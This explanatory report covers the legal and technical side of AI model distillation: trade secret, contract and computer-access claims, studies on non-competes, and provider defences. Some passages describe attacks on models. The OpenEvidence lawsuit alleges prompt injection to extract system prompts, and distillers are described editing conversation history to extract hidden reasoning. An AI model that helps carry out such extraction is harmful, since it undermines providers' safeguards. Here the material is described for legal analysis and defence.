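The Defend Trade Secrets Act took effect in every state on the same day, so researchers cannot compare states with and without it. *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?* (Hussinger 2026) instead compares industries, assuming that the Act would matter most where firms already relied on secrets. It uses the annual reports of 7,590 listed firms from 2011 to 2023. After the Act, the yearly chance that a manufacturer would mention trade secrets for the first time rose more in industries where a larger share of firms had mentioned them before the Act. For each 10 percentage points by which that share was higher, the chance rose by about three percentage points more. The increase was largest in research-intensive manufacturing.

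The two kinds of industry had followed similar trends before the Act. Patent applications did not change, which suggests that Hussinger's result does not just reflect a general rise in inventive activity. But a lawyer's advice can lead a company to add a sentence about trade secrets to its annual report even if it keeps no more secrets than before.

*Keeping Invention Confidential* (Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, 2025) examines oil and gas fracking, where outsiders can count secrets because companies must tell regulators which chemicals they pump into each well, except for ingredients they can justify as trade secrets. In states where protection had been weak, the Act raised the use of secret ingredients by 22 percentage points. The effect was larger where non-competes were harder to enforce. Wells with secret ingredients produced more, but the Act did not clearly raise their productivity.

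### Is there a secret in a model's answers?

A laboratory that sues a distiller must first identify the secret the distiller took. Weights and training methods easily qualify as trade secrets, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026), but a distiller gets only the model's answers, which the laboratory sells to anyone with an account. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) considers this nearly fatal to the claim. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on British and European law, reaches a similar conclusion about information that thousands of users can obtain.

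Lawyers who favor the laboratories reply that the secret is everything the model has learned. Millions of answers reveal a great deal of it, even though any one answer reveals almost nothing. Their best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 federal appeals court decision. Compulife ran a website where anyone could get a life insurance quote, and the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. The court agreed that no single quote was a secret, but it held that taking so many could be improper because the site implicitly allowed only as many lookups as a human could make. It compared the bot to the plane over the DuPont plant.

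Two differences weaken the comparison with distillation. The bot copied part of a database that Compulife owned, whereas a distiller, as Sokhansanj points out, does not reconstruct any file that the laboratory owns. Laboratories also provide APIs for programs to use and charge by volume, so they can hardly argue that they permitted only as many requests as a person could make by hand.

Each account's activity in the alleged campaigns also looks modest. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in 45 days, or about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could send that many. The total was extraordinary only because one user had so many accounts, so Anthropic's best argument would concern the false identities rather than the automation.

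### Are false accounts improper means?

Misrepresentation is on the statute's list, and someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names has clearly misrepresented something. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* adds that the right to reverse engineer a product belongs to people who own it outright, while an API customer has only a conditional license to use the answers. Michael Ng, a lawyer quoted in Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026), argues that distillation is not lawful merely because it is technically possible.

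Even if the accounts were dishonest, a trade secret claim can fail, because the law requires both improper means and a secret. Someone who gives a false name to enter a public lecture has lied but has not stolen a secret. Legal Layer also relies on the rule against breaching a duty of secrecy, which fits the facts poorly. A term that forbids customers to train a competing model restricts how they use the model's answers but does not require anyone to keep the answers secret. And if breaking any license condition counted as improper, a seller could make reverse engineering improper just by forbidding it in its contract.

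The two requirements overlap, however. Information loses protection if others can readily obtain it by *proper* means. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that a court could therefore protect information that is easy to extract from a model if it considers the extraction method improper. This helps a laboratory most with material it withholds from every customer, such as the full chain of thought. Sokhansanj agrees that a case about hidden reasoning would be different but sees no evidence that distillers have obtained any. Google's report of a campaign aimed at its models' chains of thought suggests that somebody has at least tried. DeepSeek's alleged requests to Claude instead asked for the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Claude would have responded by writing a new explanation, not by revealing hidden reasoning.

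### The hidden-prompt cases

The lawsuits closest to distillation so far concern system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives a model before a customer's first question. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. It accused Pathway of gaining access improperly and then using "prompt injection", questions designed to make a model reveal its instructions. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) predicted that the case would test whether extracting data from an AI system is reverse engineering or theft.

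OpenEvidence had a better case on secrecy than a distillation victim would have, because it had tried to hide the prompts from all its users. Pathway replied in June that it had only asked questions through a public interface, which JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* described as a potentially strong defense. OpenEvidence did not contest the point and filed a new complaint in August without the trade secret and copyright claims, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. As a result, no judge decided whether prompt injection is improper. Steptoe reports that the remaining claim, for breach of contract, survived another attempt to dismiss it.

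OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, which had bought Pathway and which OpenEvidence was already suing, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports. A third suit, against Veracity Health, was settled days later.

Sarah Tishler knew of no published decision on distillation in May 2026. When The New York Times asked her in June whether distillation was illegal, her answer was "not clear", according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* (2026). No AI laboratory appears to have sued a competitor over distillation by early December, and Anthropic took its complaint about Alibaba to two senators. A laboratory with a strong trade secret claim would have good reason to sue, at least if the competitor had property in the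 United States, so the lack of lawsuits is some evidence that the laboratories' lawyers have doubts. Laboratories may also want to avoid the risk that a court would rule distillation lawful or order them to disclose how they train their own models.

### Contracts, copyright and computer access

A contract claim is simpler because it does not require proof of a secret. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's terms contain similar restrictions. A laboratory would have to show that the defendant accepted the terms and broke them. But a reseller may have accepted the terms instead of the distiller, and a developer that buys saved conversations may never have had an account.

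Proving what a company did with the answers is also difficult, because a developer that checks its model against Claude sends many systematic questions and stores the replies, just as a distiller does. In the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Elon Musk admitted that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. Tishler expects accused companies to use validation as a defense.

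Copyright gives the laboratories little protection against distillation. Under US law, an AI system cannot be an author, so copyright protects a model's answer only if a human contributed enough to it. Distillation does not copy the laboratory's software either. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) draws on two video game cases, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, in which courts allowed a company to copy a competitor's code temporarily to learn how to make a compatible product. A distiller copies less code than either of those companies did, but it hopes to replace the competitor's product, not just work with it.

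Sokhansanj considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, more promising. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to see information does not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose, so ordinary violations of terms of use are not enough. But a developer that returns under false names after a laboratory has closed its accounts is evading a restriction on access. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's details on a public state website to reach protected records. A court might distinguish that case from distillation because the records were closed to the public, while Claude's answers are for sale. An advantage of this approach is that it would punish the deception without making distillation itself illegal, so it would not threaten a student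 who trains a small model on answers from an honest account.

It is hard to bring any of these claims against a company further down the chain, which never accepted the closed model's terms. Tishler points out that under trade secret law, a start-up that builds on a distilled open-weight model could be liable if it "knew or had reason to know" that someone had obtained the secret improperly. Legislators wrote that rule for secrets that pass between identifiable people, and it is unclear how it would apply to a file that thousands of strangers can download. After the public accusations of 2026, a company that trains on Kimi's answers would find it harder to claim ignorance, although accusations alone do not prove that anyone obtained a secret improperly.

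### Defendants abroad

Most of the accused developers are in China. Federal trade secret law can cover acts abroad if part of the wrongdoing took place in the United States, and a laboratory could argue that each request to an American data center meets this condition. Even if it won, it would still have to collect damages or get a court order enforced. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and American customers, so its business could suffer if it ignored a judgment, but a start-up that publishes its weights for free may have no American assets to collect from.

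Foreign courts would apply their own rules. The European Union's directive on trade secrets also allows some reverse engineering of lawfully obtained products, which would raise the same argument about false accounts. Sokhansanj reports that in the United States, talk of theft and worry that milder measures may not be enough have led to interest in using trade secret laws, including their criminal penalties and sanctions, against developers overseas. Sokhansanj sees a real risk that if the government defined distillation itself as trade secret theft for this purpose, the definition would eventually carry over into lawsuits between private companies.

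### Where the law fits

Theft by insiders raises few of these problems. The employer can usually point to a particular file, a record of who opened it and a confidentiality agreement, and the employee cannot defend a secret download as reverse engineering. Png cites research showing that more than 75 percent of trade secret cases in state courts, and over half of those in federal courts, involved a current or former employee.

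The case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, had all these elements. According to the indictment, he pasted text from confidential files into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was working with one Chinese start-up and founding another. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors did not need to show that anyone had used the files to build a competing system.

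The new employer is harder to hold responsible than the departing employee. In 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying files before he left for a job at OpenAI, and then sued OpenAI too. In February 2026, a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had alleged too little about OpenAI's own conduct, but allowed xAI to file a new version. A company can legally hire several people from a competitor, even if one turns out to have taken files, unless it encouraged the theft or used the material.

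A recruit could also bring knowledge that helps his new employer with distillation. Tishler describes an engineer who knows which questions best draw out his old laboratory's model and uses them to run his new employer's distillation program. Any customer might be able to ask every one of those questions, but the list could still be a trade secret. His old laboratory might then have a better case over the list than over the millions of answers obtained with it.

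Trade secret law clearly covers stolen weights, but it helps less once they are public. Anyone who leaks a secret is liable, but the leaked information may no longer count as a secret, in which case the law doesn't restrain people who find it innocently. Mistral could have sued the customer's employee who released its model, but it could not have sued everyone who had heard of the file.

The law is also weak when an honest engineer takes know-how to a new job in her head, because her old employer would have to separate its secrets from her general skill. In 1911 a New York court said, in a passage that Contigiani and colleagues quote, that no court can make a man who changes employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory".

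## What do non-compete agreements stop, and at what cost?

A non-compete agreement bars a former engineer from working for competitors, usually for one or two years, so her old employer does not have to prove that she took a secret. California has refused to enforce almost all such agreements since the 1800s, and lawyers and economists disagree about how much this has helped its technology companies.

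### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In the 1970s the United States had two large clusters of computer and electronics firms, one in Silicon Valley and one along Route 128, a highway around Boston. Twenty years later Silicon Valley was far ahead. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson suggested that employment law was part of the reason. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so engineers who took their ideas elsewhere risked a lawsuit. California did not, so engineers there could join a competitor or start their own company. Gilson argued that each Californian firm lost some knowledge when employees left but also gained some from its neighbors, and that firms across the region learned faster overall. He did not claim that the same rule would suit every industry. Johnson and colleagues set out to test his argument.

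Defenders of non-competes reply that two regions are too few to identify a cause. Many Boston firms made minicomputers, and cheap personal computers would have ruined that business under any employment law. Engineers around Boston also often changed jobs and founded companies, whatever their contracts said. Californian employers had other ways to keep people and ideas, such as deferred pay and trade secret lawsuits. Google sued Uber in 2017 after one of its self-driving car engineers left to found a company that Uber then bought, and the two settled for about $245 million.

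The defenders also argue that non-competes encourage investment. Suppose a firm spends $500,000 training an engineer, which makes her worth $800,000 more to any company in the industry. A rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her most of that $800,000 in extra pay. Her employer must match the offer or lose her, and either way it does not recover its $500,000. A firm that expects this will not train her. If the firm can enforce a non-compete, the rival cannot bid for her and the training pays off. The same reasoning applies to research whose results engineers remember when they leave, which makes this a smaller version of Arrow's problem.

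### What happened when states changed their rules

Most states enforce a non-compete only if a court finds it reasonable, but what counts as reasonable varies by state. Johnson and colleagues use an index that scores seven features of each state's law from 0 to 10, including how much the employer has to prove and whether a judge may rewrite an overly broad agreement. Each state's overall score is a weighted sum of the seven, which they express on a scale from 0 to 1.

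Court rulings can change a state's score. Employers sometimes ask people to sign a non-compete after they have started work, and a contract normally binds someone only if she gets something in return. In 2002 a judge in a Virginia case held that letting an employee keep her job was not enough, which cut the state's score on that feature from 8 to 3. Two years later the Ohio Supreme Court held that it was enough, according to Mueller's *Non-Compete Agreements and Labor Allocation Across Product Markets*.

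Such rulings are useful to economists because a judge settling a dispute between one company and one worker is probably not reacting to trends in the state's patents. Johnson and colleagues count 73 changes in state law from 1991 to 2014, and courts made 90 percent of them. For their main estimate, they took 15 states whose first change came early enough to observe ten years of effects, and compared each with 11 states that never changed their law. They used an event study, which counts years from each state's own change. Changes in 1996 and 2003 both count as year 0, so the researchers can average their effects.

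Patents in the two groups of states followed similar trends before year 0. Afterwards, states that made enforcement stricter fell further and further behind for at least ten years. An average tightening, 0.08 points on the scale, reduced citation-weighted patents by 16 percent when the economists compared whole states, and by 18 percent when they compared the same field of technology across states. They consider this similar to the effect of a 10 percent increase in the after-tax cost of research.

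The estimate is negative in 10 of the 15 states and close to zero in three more, so it does not depend on one or two unusual states. It also barely changes when the economists account for state trade secret laws. They left out California, Washington and Vermont because patenting there followed such unusual trends that no other state offered a fair comparison. Adding the three back makes the effect larger, if anything, but the main estimate contains no direct evidence from California, where most leading American AI laboratories have their headquarters.

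### Did the inventions just move to other states?

Inventors who move to escape a strict law would make the national loss look bigger than it is, so Johnson and colleagues also compared whole fields of technology across the United States. If 40 percent of a field's patents come from a state that tightens its law by 0.1 points, and no other state changes its law, the field's exposure is 0.04. If strict laws only moved inventions between states, a field's exposure would not affect its national total.

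More exposed fields produced fewer patents nationwide. The economists estimate that if every state tightened its law by the average amount, citation-weighted patents would fall by 23 percent, more than the 18 percent for one state acting alone. The 23 percent figure is an extrapolation, since no such nationwide change has happened, and it assumes that the exposed fields would otherwise have grown like the rest. The damage might cross state lines partly because many companies have laboratories in several states. Patents in a state fell by 2.6 percent when enforcement tightened by an average amount in the other states where its companies worked.

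### Fewer inventions, or more secrets?

A fall in patents would matter much less if firms were still making the same inventions but keeping them secret. Ganglmair and Reimers found that stronger trade secret law leads firms to keep some processes secret instead of patenting them. Non-competes could have the same effect, because a secret is safer when the people who know it cannot join a competitor.

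Johnson and colleagues tested whether firms were replacing patents with secrecy by looking at drugs and medical devices, where firms patent nearly every new product because competitors can easily take it apart and copy it. Patents fell there too, although the estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. They also checked the annual reports of listed companies, which have to discuss valuable trade secrets. An average tightening of the law made a company about 1 percent more likely to mention them, and the data rule out an increase of more than 2.9 percent. The national results are further evidence against a shift to secrecy, because a firm has no new reason to prefer secrecy when only another state's law changes.

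"Breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, seem to have fallen more than ordinary patents, so the missing patents were probably not mainly trivial ones.

### More investment, less invention

The defenders of non-competes appear to be right about investment. After an average tightening of non-compete rules, listed companies increased their research and development spending by 10.4 percent relative to their assets, while their spending on buildings and equipment did not change. But the same companies got fewer inventions from their research, as their citation-weighted patents fell by 32 percent. The evidence on investment is also mixed. Johnson and colleagues cite a study by Jessica Jeffers that found more physical investment and no change in research.

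Gilson would say that these firms were learning less from each other. If so, stricter enforcement should mainly reduce inventions that build on other firms' work. Johnson and colleagues therefore separated patents that cite at least one other American firm from those that cite none. They describe the effect on the first group as twice as large. Their ten-year estimates imply a fall of about 12 percent for the first group and 4 percent for the second, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the first five years after a change in enforcement.

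The economists had to correct their evidence on job moves, because patents show that an inventor has changed employers only if she files again at the new firm. A law that reduces patenting therefore also hides some moves. To measure this effect, they simulated inventors who change jobs at a constant 8 percent per year regardless of the law. After an average tightening of the law, the simulated moves visible in the patent record fell by about 7 percent, only because there were fewer patents to record them. Recorded moves by real inventors fell by about 11 percent. Subtracting the false decline leaves a true decline of 3.5 percent, and census data on job changes in high-technology industries gave almost the same result.

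The 3.5 percent fall in moves seems too small to explain a 16 to 18 percent fall in patents. Fields where moves fell most also lost the most patents, at a ratio of roughly one to one. Taken literally, that ratio means the fall in moves explains only about a fifth of the lost patents. A decline in new companies may account for some of the rest. In innovative industries, the number of new places of business fell by 3.1 percent and the number of jobs they created by 7 percent, and patents by start-ups fell about twice as much as those by other companies. Inventors may also try less hard when competitors cannot hire them, which is how Contigiani and colleagues explained the losses they found under the inevitable disclosure doctrine.

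Johnson and colleagues suggest that each firm gains from binding its own staff with non-competes but makes hiring and learning harder for all the others. This could explain why firms want the agreements even if they reduce invention at the firms that use them. Suppose each of five firms can save $10 million by using non-competes, but doing so costs each of the other four $3 million. Every firm is better off using them, whatever the others do. When all five do so, each saves $10 million but loses $12 million, leaving it $2 million worse off than if none had used them.

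### A second study

Michael Lipsitz, one of the three economists, worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that tried to ban non-competes in 2024, so an independent estimate is useful. *Innovation through Labor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2024) drew on 26 changes in state law between 1991 and 2016. It first examined the Ohio ruling of 2004 by comparing Ohio with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. After the ruling, Ohio's patents and its inventors' moves between employers in the state fell significantly below the levels in that mix.

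Reinmuth and Rockall's latest figures for all the changes show that company patents fall by about 14 percent within five years of a typical tightening. The loss is 32 percent in young fields, such as many areas of software, and about 13 percent in older ones. It is 23 percent at firms that have ever received venture capital. Patents that cite few earlier inventions, a sign of originality, fall by 21 percent.

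Firms also begin to cite their own earlier patents more and other firms' patents less, as they would if less knowledge were reaching them from outside. The mix of process and product patents stays about the same, whereas a switch to secrecy should reduce process patents more than product patents, because processes are easier to hide.

The two studies agree closely on patents but not on everything else:

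| After an average tightening | Johnson and colleagues | Reinmuth and Rockall |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 16 to 18% fewer, weighted by citations | 14% fewer after five years |
| Inventors changing employers | 3.5% fewer | 31% fewer (64% at venture-backed firms) |
| New businesses | 3.1% fewer in innovative industries | Little change |
| Patents by new firms | Fall about twice as much as other firms' | Small fall |
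| Patents by established firms | Fall, although research spending rises | Large fall |
| Patents in other states | Fall | Little change |

The disagreement about new businesses may come from what each study counted. In their 2024 draft, Reinmuth and Rockall counted applications to start any kind of business, and a strict non-compete law will not stop many people from applying to open a restaurant. Johnson and colleagues counted places of business that opened in innovative industries, which can include new branches of existing companies. The start-ups they studied were firms listed in the directory Crunchbase, some of them presumably several years old, whereas Reinmuth and Rockall looked at newly founded firms.

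The two studies differ on established firms mainly in interpretation. Reinmuth and Rockall conclude from the fall in these firms' patents that non-competes do not strengthen their incentives to innovate. Johnson and colleagues find the same fall but also a rise in research spending, so they think non-competes do strengthen the incentive but other effects outweigh it.

The correction in the first study is too small to explain the difference in job moves, since even the uncorrected fall was only 11 percent. Reinmuth and Rockall's estimate was 22 percent in the 2024 draft, so it also depends on how they analyze the data. Hawaii's 2015 ban on non-competes for technology workers offers a separate check. Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues found that after the ban, job moves rose by 11 percent and the pay of new hires by 4 percent. The rise in moves means that the agreements had been preventing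 about one move in ten.

Workers therefore bear part of the cost. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimate that technology workers who start in a state with average enforcement earn 4.6 percent less over the next eight years than those who start where courts do not enforce non-competes. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) found that stricter enforcement in one state also harms workers across its borders.

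### Beyond patents

Many improvements, such as a better way to organize a factory, are never patented, so Reinmuth and Rockall also measured the productivity of listed companies. It fell by about 6 percent within five years of a typical tightening of non-compete rules. Patenting fell before productivity did, as one would expect if a shortage of new ideas caused the drop in productivity.

Chang and colleagues point out that non-competes could lower productivity by discouraging effort, keeping people in jobs that suit them badly or reducing innovation, but could also raise it by encouraging investment, so theory alone does not settle the net effect. To help study it, they published a dataset in 2026 on manufacturing in every state from 1987 to 2021. Economists can use it to measure output per worker across a state's whole manufacturing sector, including firms that have no patents and are not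 publicly traded.

### Ways around an agreement

Some inventors respond to stricter enforcement of non-competes by leaving their industry. Mueller followed roughly 600,000 inventors at American companies from 1976 to 2018, during which states made enforcement stricter nine times. After these changes, an additional 1.5 in every 100 inventors per year moved to an employer in another industry, a 35 percent increase. The effect appeared only among inventors whose employers relied on non-competes, which makes it more likely that the agreements caused the moves.

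The inventors' own technology was a worse match for their new employers', with a similarity 20 percent lower than among people who had changed industries without this pressure. The movers' later patents were also less valuable than those of inventors who stayed, though the two groups had performed equally well before. Because the movers chose to leave, this comparison cannot prove that moving made them less productive, but it suggests that non-competes can push inventors toward firms that have less use for their knowledge.

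Other inventors waited longer between jobs after a state tightened its non-compete law, especially those who then joined a close competitor. In those cases the agreement delayed the transfer of knowledge but did not prevent it.

Employers that can't use non-competes can still sue under trade secret law. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Greenwood, Kobayashi and Starr, 2024) found that, in the long run, firms filed fewer trade secret claims after a state banned non-competes, even though more people changed jobs. The loss of lawsuits that combined trade secret and non-compete claims did not explain the decline. Fewer lawsuits do not prove that fewer secrets leaked, since employers never discover some leaks and decide not to sue over others.

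Greenwood and colleagues also report that firms seemed to rely more on trade secrets after a ban. This is further evidence that secrecy does not explain the fall in patents. If firms rely more on secrecy when non-competes are weakened, they should rely on it less when non-competes are strengthened, and so patent more.

### What carries over to AI?

Non-competes slow the spread of knowledge but don't stop it. Estimates of the reduction in job moves range from 3.5 to 31 percent for inventors in general, and Reinmuth and Rockall found a 64 percent reduction at venture-backed firms. If ten engineers know a new training method and each has a 20 percent chance of joining a rival within a year, the chance that at least one does so is 89 percent. A stricter law that cut each engineer's chance by 31 percent would lower that to 77 percent, and one that cut it by 64 percent would lower it to 53 percent.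 In either case, a secret that fits into one sentence would be more likely than not to get out. The spread of tacit knowledge depends more on how many people move and how long they work with their new colleagues, so a restriction would slow it more.

Non-competes reduce innovation at the firms they are supposed to protect, and would do so even if no foreign rival were trying to catch up. For AI, the most relevant estimates are probably those for young fields and venture-backed firms, where the losses are larger than average. The argument that non-competes encourage investment also looks weak for AI laboratories in California, which have paid for extremely expensive training runs without being able to enforce such agreements.

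But patents are a poor record of AI research, much of which appears in papers or stays secret, and they do not show whether a lost invention would have been dangerous. A patent count also totals inventions across all firms, so it does not measure one laboratory's lead over another. If a strict law slowed a leader and its followers equally, patents would fall but the capability lag might stay the same.

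The harm to innovation from non-competes might also take much longer to appear than the benefit to an AI laboratory. The losses in patents build up over five to ten years, but the best open-weight models have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones. An agreement that keeps a researcher out for a year might therefore protect most of what she knows about her old laboratory's current model, because the details would be obsolete by the time she could use them. A year's delay could protect an AI laboratory better than it protects a chemical company whose processes change slowly.

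The studies also measure the effects of only modest changes in the law. An average tightening moves a state less than a tenth of the way along the scale, and nobody knows whether going from California's rules to strict enforcement would have ten times the effect.

### The law in late 2026

State law still decides whether an employer can enforce a non-compete. California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban them, and Washington, the home of Microsoft and Amazon, will do so from June 30, 2027, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026). Washington's ban will apply to existing agreements as well as new ones. It will also apply to clauses that make people forfeit benefits if they join a competitor, which could matter to AI researchers who receive much of their pay in shares. Other states have narrower limits, and Mueller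 describes Florida as the strictest enforcer.

The federal government nearly replaced this patchwork. In May 2024 the FTC published a rule that would have banned new non-competes from September 4 of that year and made existing ones unenforceable, except those of senior executives. Employers and trade groups sued. FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) records that one federal court refused to block the rule, a second blocked it only for the company that had sued, and a third, in Texas, set it aside entirely, ruling that the agency had exceeded its authority and acted arbitrarily.

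The FTC appealed, but after a change of leadership it voted 3 to 1 on September 5, 2025, to drop its appeals. Ferguson (2025) objected in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the rule would have ended thirty million private contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. The agency removed the rule from the federal code on February 12, 2026. It now challenges employers' agreements case by case, according to Paul, Weiss's *FTC Shifts Approach to Non-Compete Enforcement*.

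Congress could still pass a national law. On September 1, 2026, Representatives Scott Peters, a Democrat, and Tom Kean, a Republican, reintroduced the Workforce Mobility Act, which would restrict non-competes for most workers, according to Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026). Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district lies in Silicon Valley, introduced a narrower bill in October. It would protect only workers who earn less than a threshold, reportedly $100,000 a year, according to EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026). At that threshold, the bill would not cover even junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, who earn more than three times as much.

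## How well can distillation be contained?

A provider can try to stop distillation by closing accounts, revealing less or changing what it reveals, because every answer comes from its own machines or from those of a cloud company that runs the model for it. This is more direct control than an employer has in California, where a non-compete cannot be used to keep know-how from a competitor. But these measures can also hurt honest customers, who ask many of the same questions as distillers and need good answers.

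### Closing accounts and checking identities

CNAS divides the signs of distillation into four groups: what the user asks for, who holds the account, where the requests come from and how the account is used over time. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for traffic on the scale of a whole company.

Each sign is weak by itself. The accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per day, so a provider has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts are part of one campaign, even when resellers have mixed in other customers' requests.

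Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to Xu Chao (许超), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Closing accounts quickly matters because resellers can treat closures as a business expense. CNAS found that one reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its operating costs. Suppose a false account costs $20 to set up and sends 26 requests per day. The setup adds less than two cents to the price of each answer if the account lasts 45 days, but 77 cents if it lasts one day.

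Stricter identity checks also make false accounts harder to open. For example, a provider could ask for a company registration before it allows heavy use. But distillers can buy access from people who have already passed the checks, and CNAS gives no estimate of how much such checks reduce distillation. The checks would also be a nuisance for students and small firms. Toner told the senators that many ways of clamping down would probably flag legitimate activity by mistake and create barriers to normal commercial use.

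### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can also leave the account open and return less information. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested how well this works. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Jiang applied nine defenses to the same answers and fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller Qwen model on each version.

Removing the reasoning and leaving only the final answer cut the student's score on MATH-500 from 67.8 to 31.4 percent. It did not lower the score on a test of short programming tasks, probably because a program already contains most of the reasoning behind it. None of the other defenses made a large difference on any test. However, Jiang compared each student with one that had learned from unprotected answers, not with the same model before training. The student was already a capable model, so some of the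 high scores may reflect what it knew beforehand.

Many providers show customers a summary of the reasoning, which protects less against distillation than hiding the reasoning entirely. Xu reports that Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Students scored 80.4 percent when trained on the full reasoning and 71.8 percent when trained on summaries. How much of the benefit the summaries preserved depends on the students' score before training. If that score were 60 percent, a hypothetical figure, the summaries would have provided 58 percent of the improvement that the full reasoning did.

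Distillers have also tried to extract reasoning that a provider hides. In a long conversation through Anthropic's API, the customer's software sends earlier messages back with each new request, along with a record of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says on a support page that distillers commonly edit the messages around this record to extract the reasoning. Anthropic now blocks such edits, a measure it calls "preserved thinking". At first it applied the measure only to new accounts, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers every API account. Some developers who edit earlier messages for legitimate reasons have to change their software.

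According to Xu, Anthropic also added a classifier (a program that sorts requests) to block attempts to extract reasoning, and it tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for the blocked requests. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, but that can still affect many people when distillation is rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are extraction attempts and the classifier catches 900 of them. At an error rate of one in 1,000, it would also block 999 legitimate requests, so more than half of the charges for blocked requests would fall on customers who had done nothing wrong.

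The measures seem to work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that they have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Neither figure includes distillation that Anthropic fails to recognize, and the second also excludes ordinary answers, which a student model can still learn from.

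The difference between a 90 percent cut and a 99 percent cut is important. A 90 percent cut would have reduced the roughly 288 billion tokens that Alibaba allegedly obtained to 29 billion, still 4.5 to 7 times as much text as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A 99 percent cut would have left about 3 billion, roughly half to three quarters as much as DeepSeek used.

Anthropic also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. Anthropic points out that distillers are paying customers, so a provider can earn more by not blocking them. It warns that distillers will move to less protected models if other companies don't defend theirs.

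### Making the answers harder to learn from

Providers can also alter their answers so that people can still use them but a student model learns less. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, describe this as a contest between the teacher's provider and the distiller. Let *v*(*y*) be how much an answer *y* would help the student, and *π*(*y*) the probability that the unprotected teacher gives it. The provider's best defense is to make helpful answers rarer, and the distiller's best reply is to give the helpful answers that remain more weight in training:

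$$\pi_{\text{released}}(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{-\lambda v(y)}, \qquad \pi_{\text{training}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{released}}(y)\,e^{\eta v(y)}$$

*λ* is the strength of the defense and *η* the strength of the distiller's countermeasure. Suppose a teacher has two equally likely ways to answer, one with a value of 1 for the student and one with a value of 0. With *λ* at 1, the defense reduces the more useful kind from 50 to 27 percent of the answers. A distiller that reweights the answers with *η* at 1 brings that kind back to 50 percent of the training, which cancels the defense. The provider can suppress useful answers further, but then customers get stranger answers. The distiller can only select from the answers it received, which limits how much it can recover.

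Earlier research had mostly tested defenses against student models that train on every answer equally. Allouah and colleagues found that students that gave more weight to the most useful answers scored roughly 50 percent higher on two sets of mathematics problems, so a student that seemed stuck at 20 percent might reach 30. They consider this a lower limit on what a distiller could recover, because theirs only reweighted the answers.

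They also developed a faster defense, in which a small model helps choose the teacher's words. Generating an answer this way takes 1.6 times as long as normal, compared with 2.9 times for the best earlier method. A provider that used it for every customer would still need about 60 percent more computing time for the same number of answers.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the reasoning instead. On grade-school math problems, student models learned less from the altered text, even after the paraphrasing program DIPPER had rewritten it. But DIPPER is an older program, and a company that trains frontier models has much better rewriting tools. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) alters the teacher's output probabilities. This weakened student models even when they also trained on the correct answers. However, it matters little for APIs that don't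 reveal the full probabilities.

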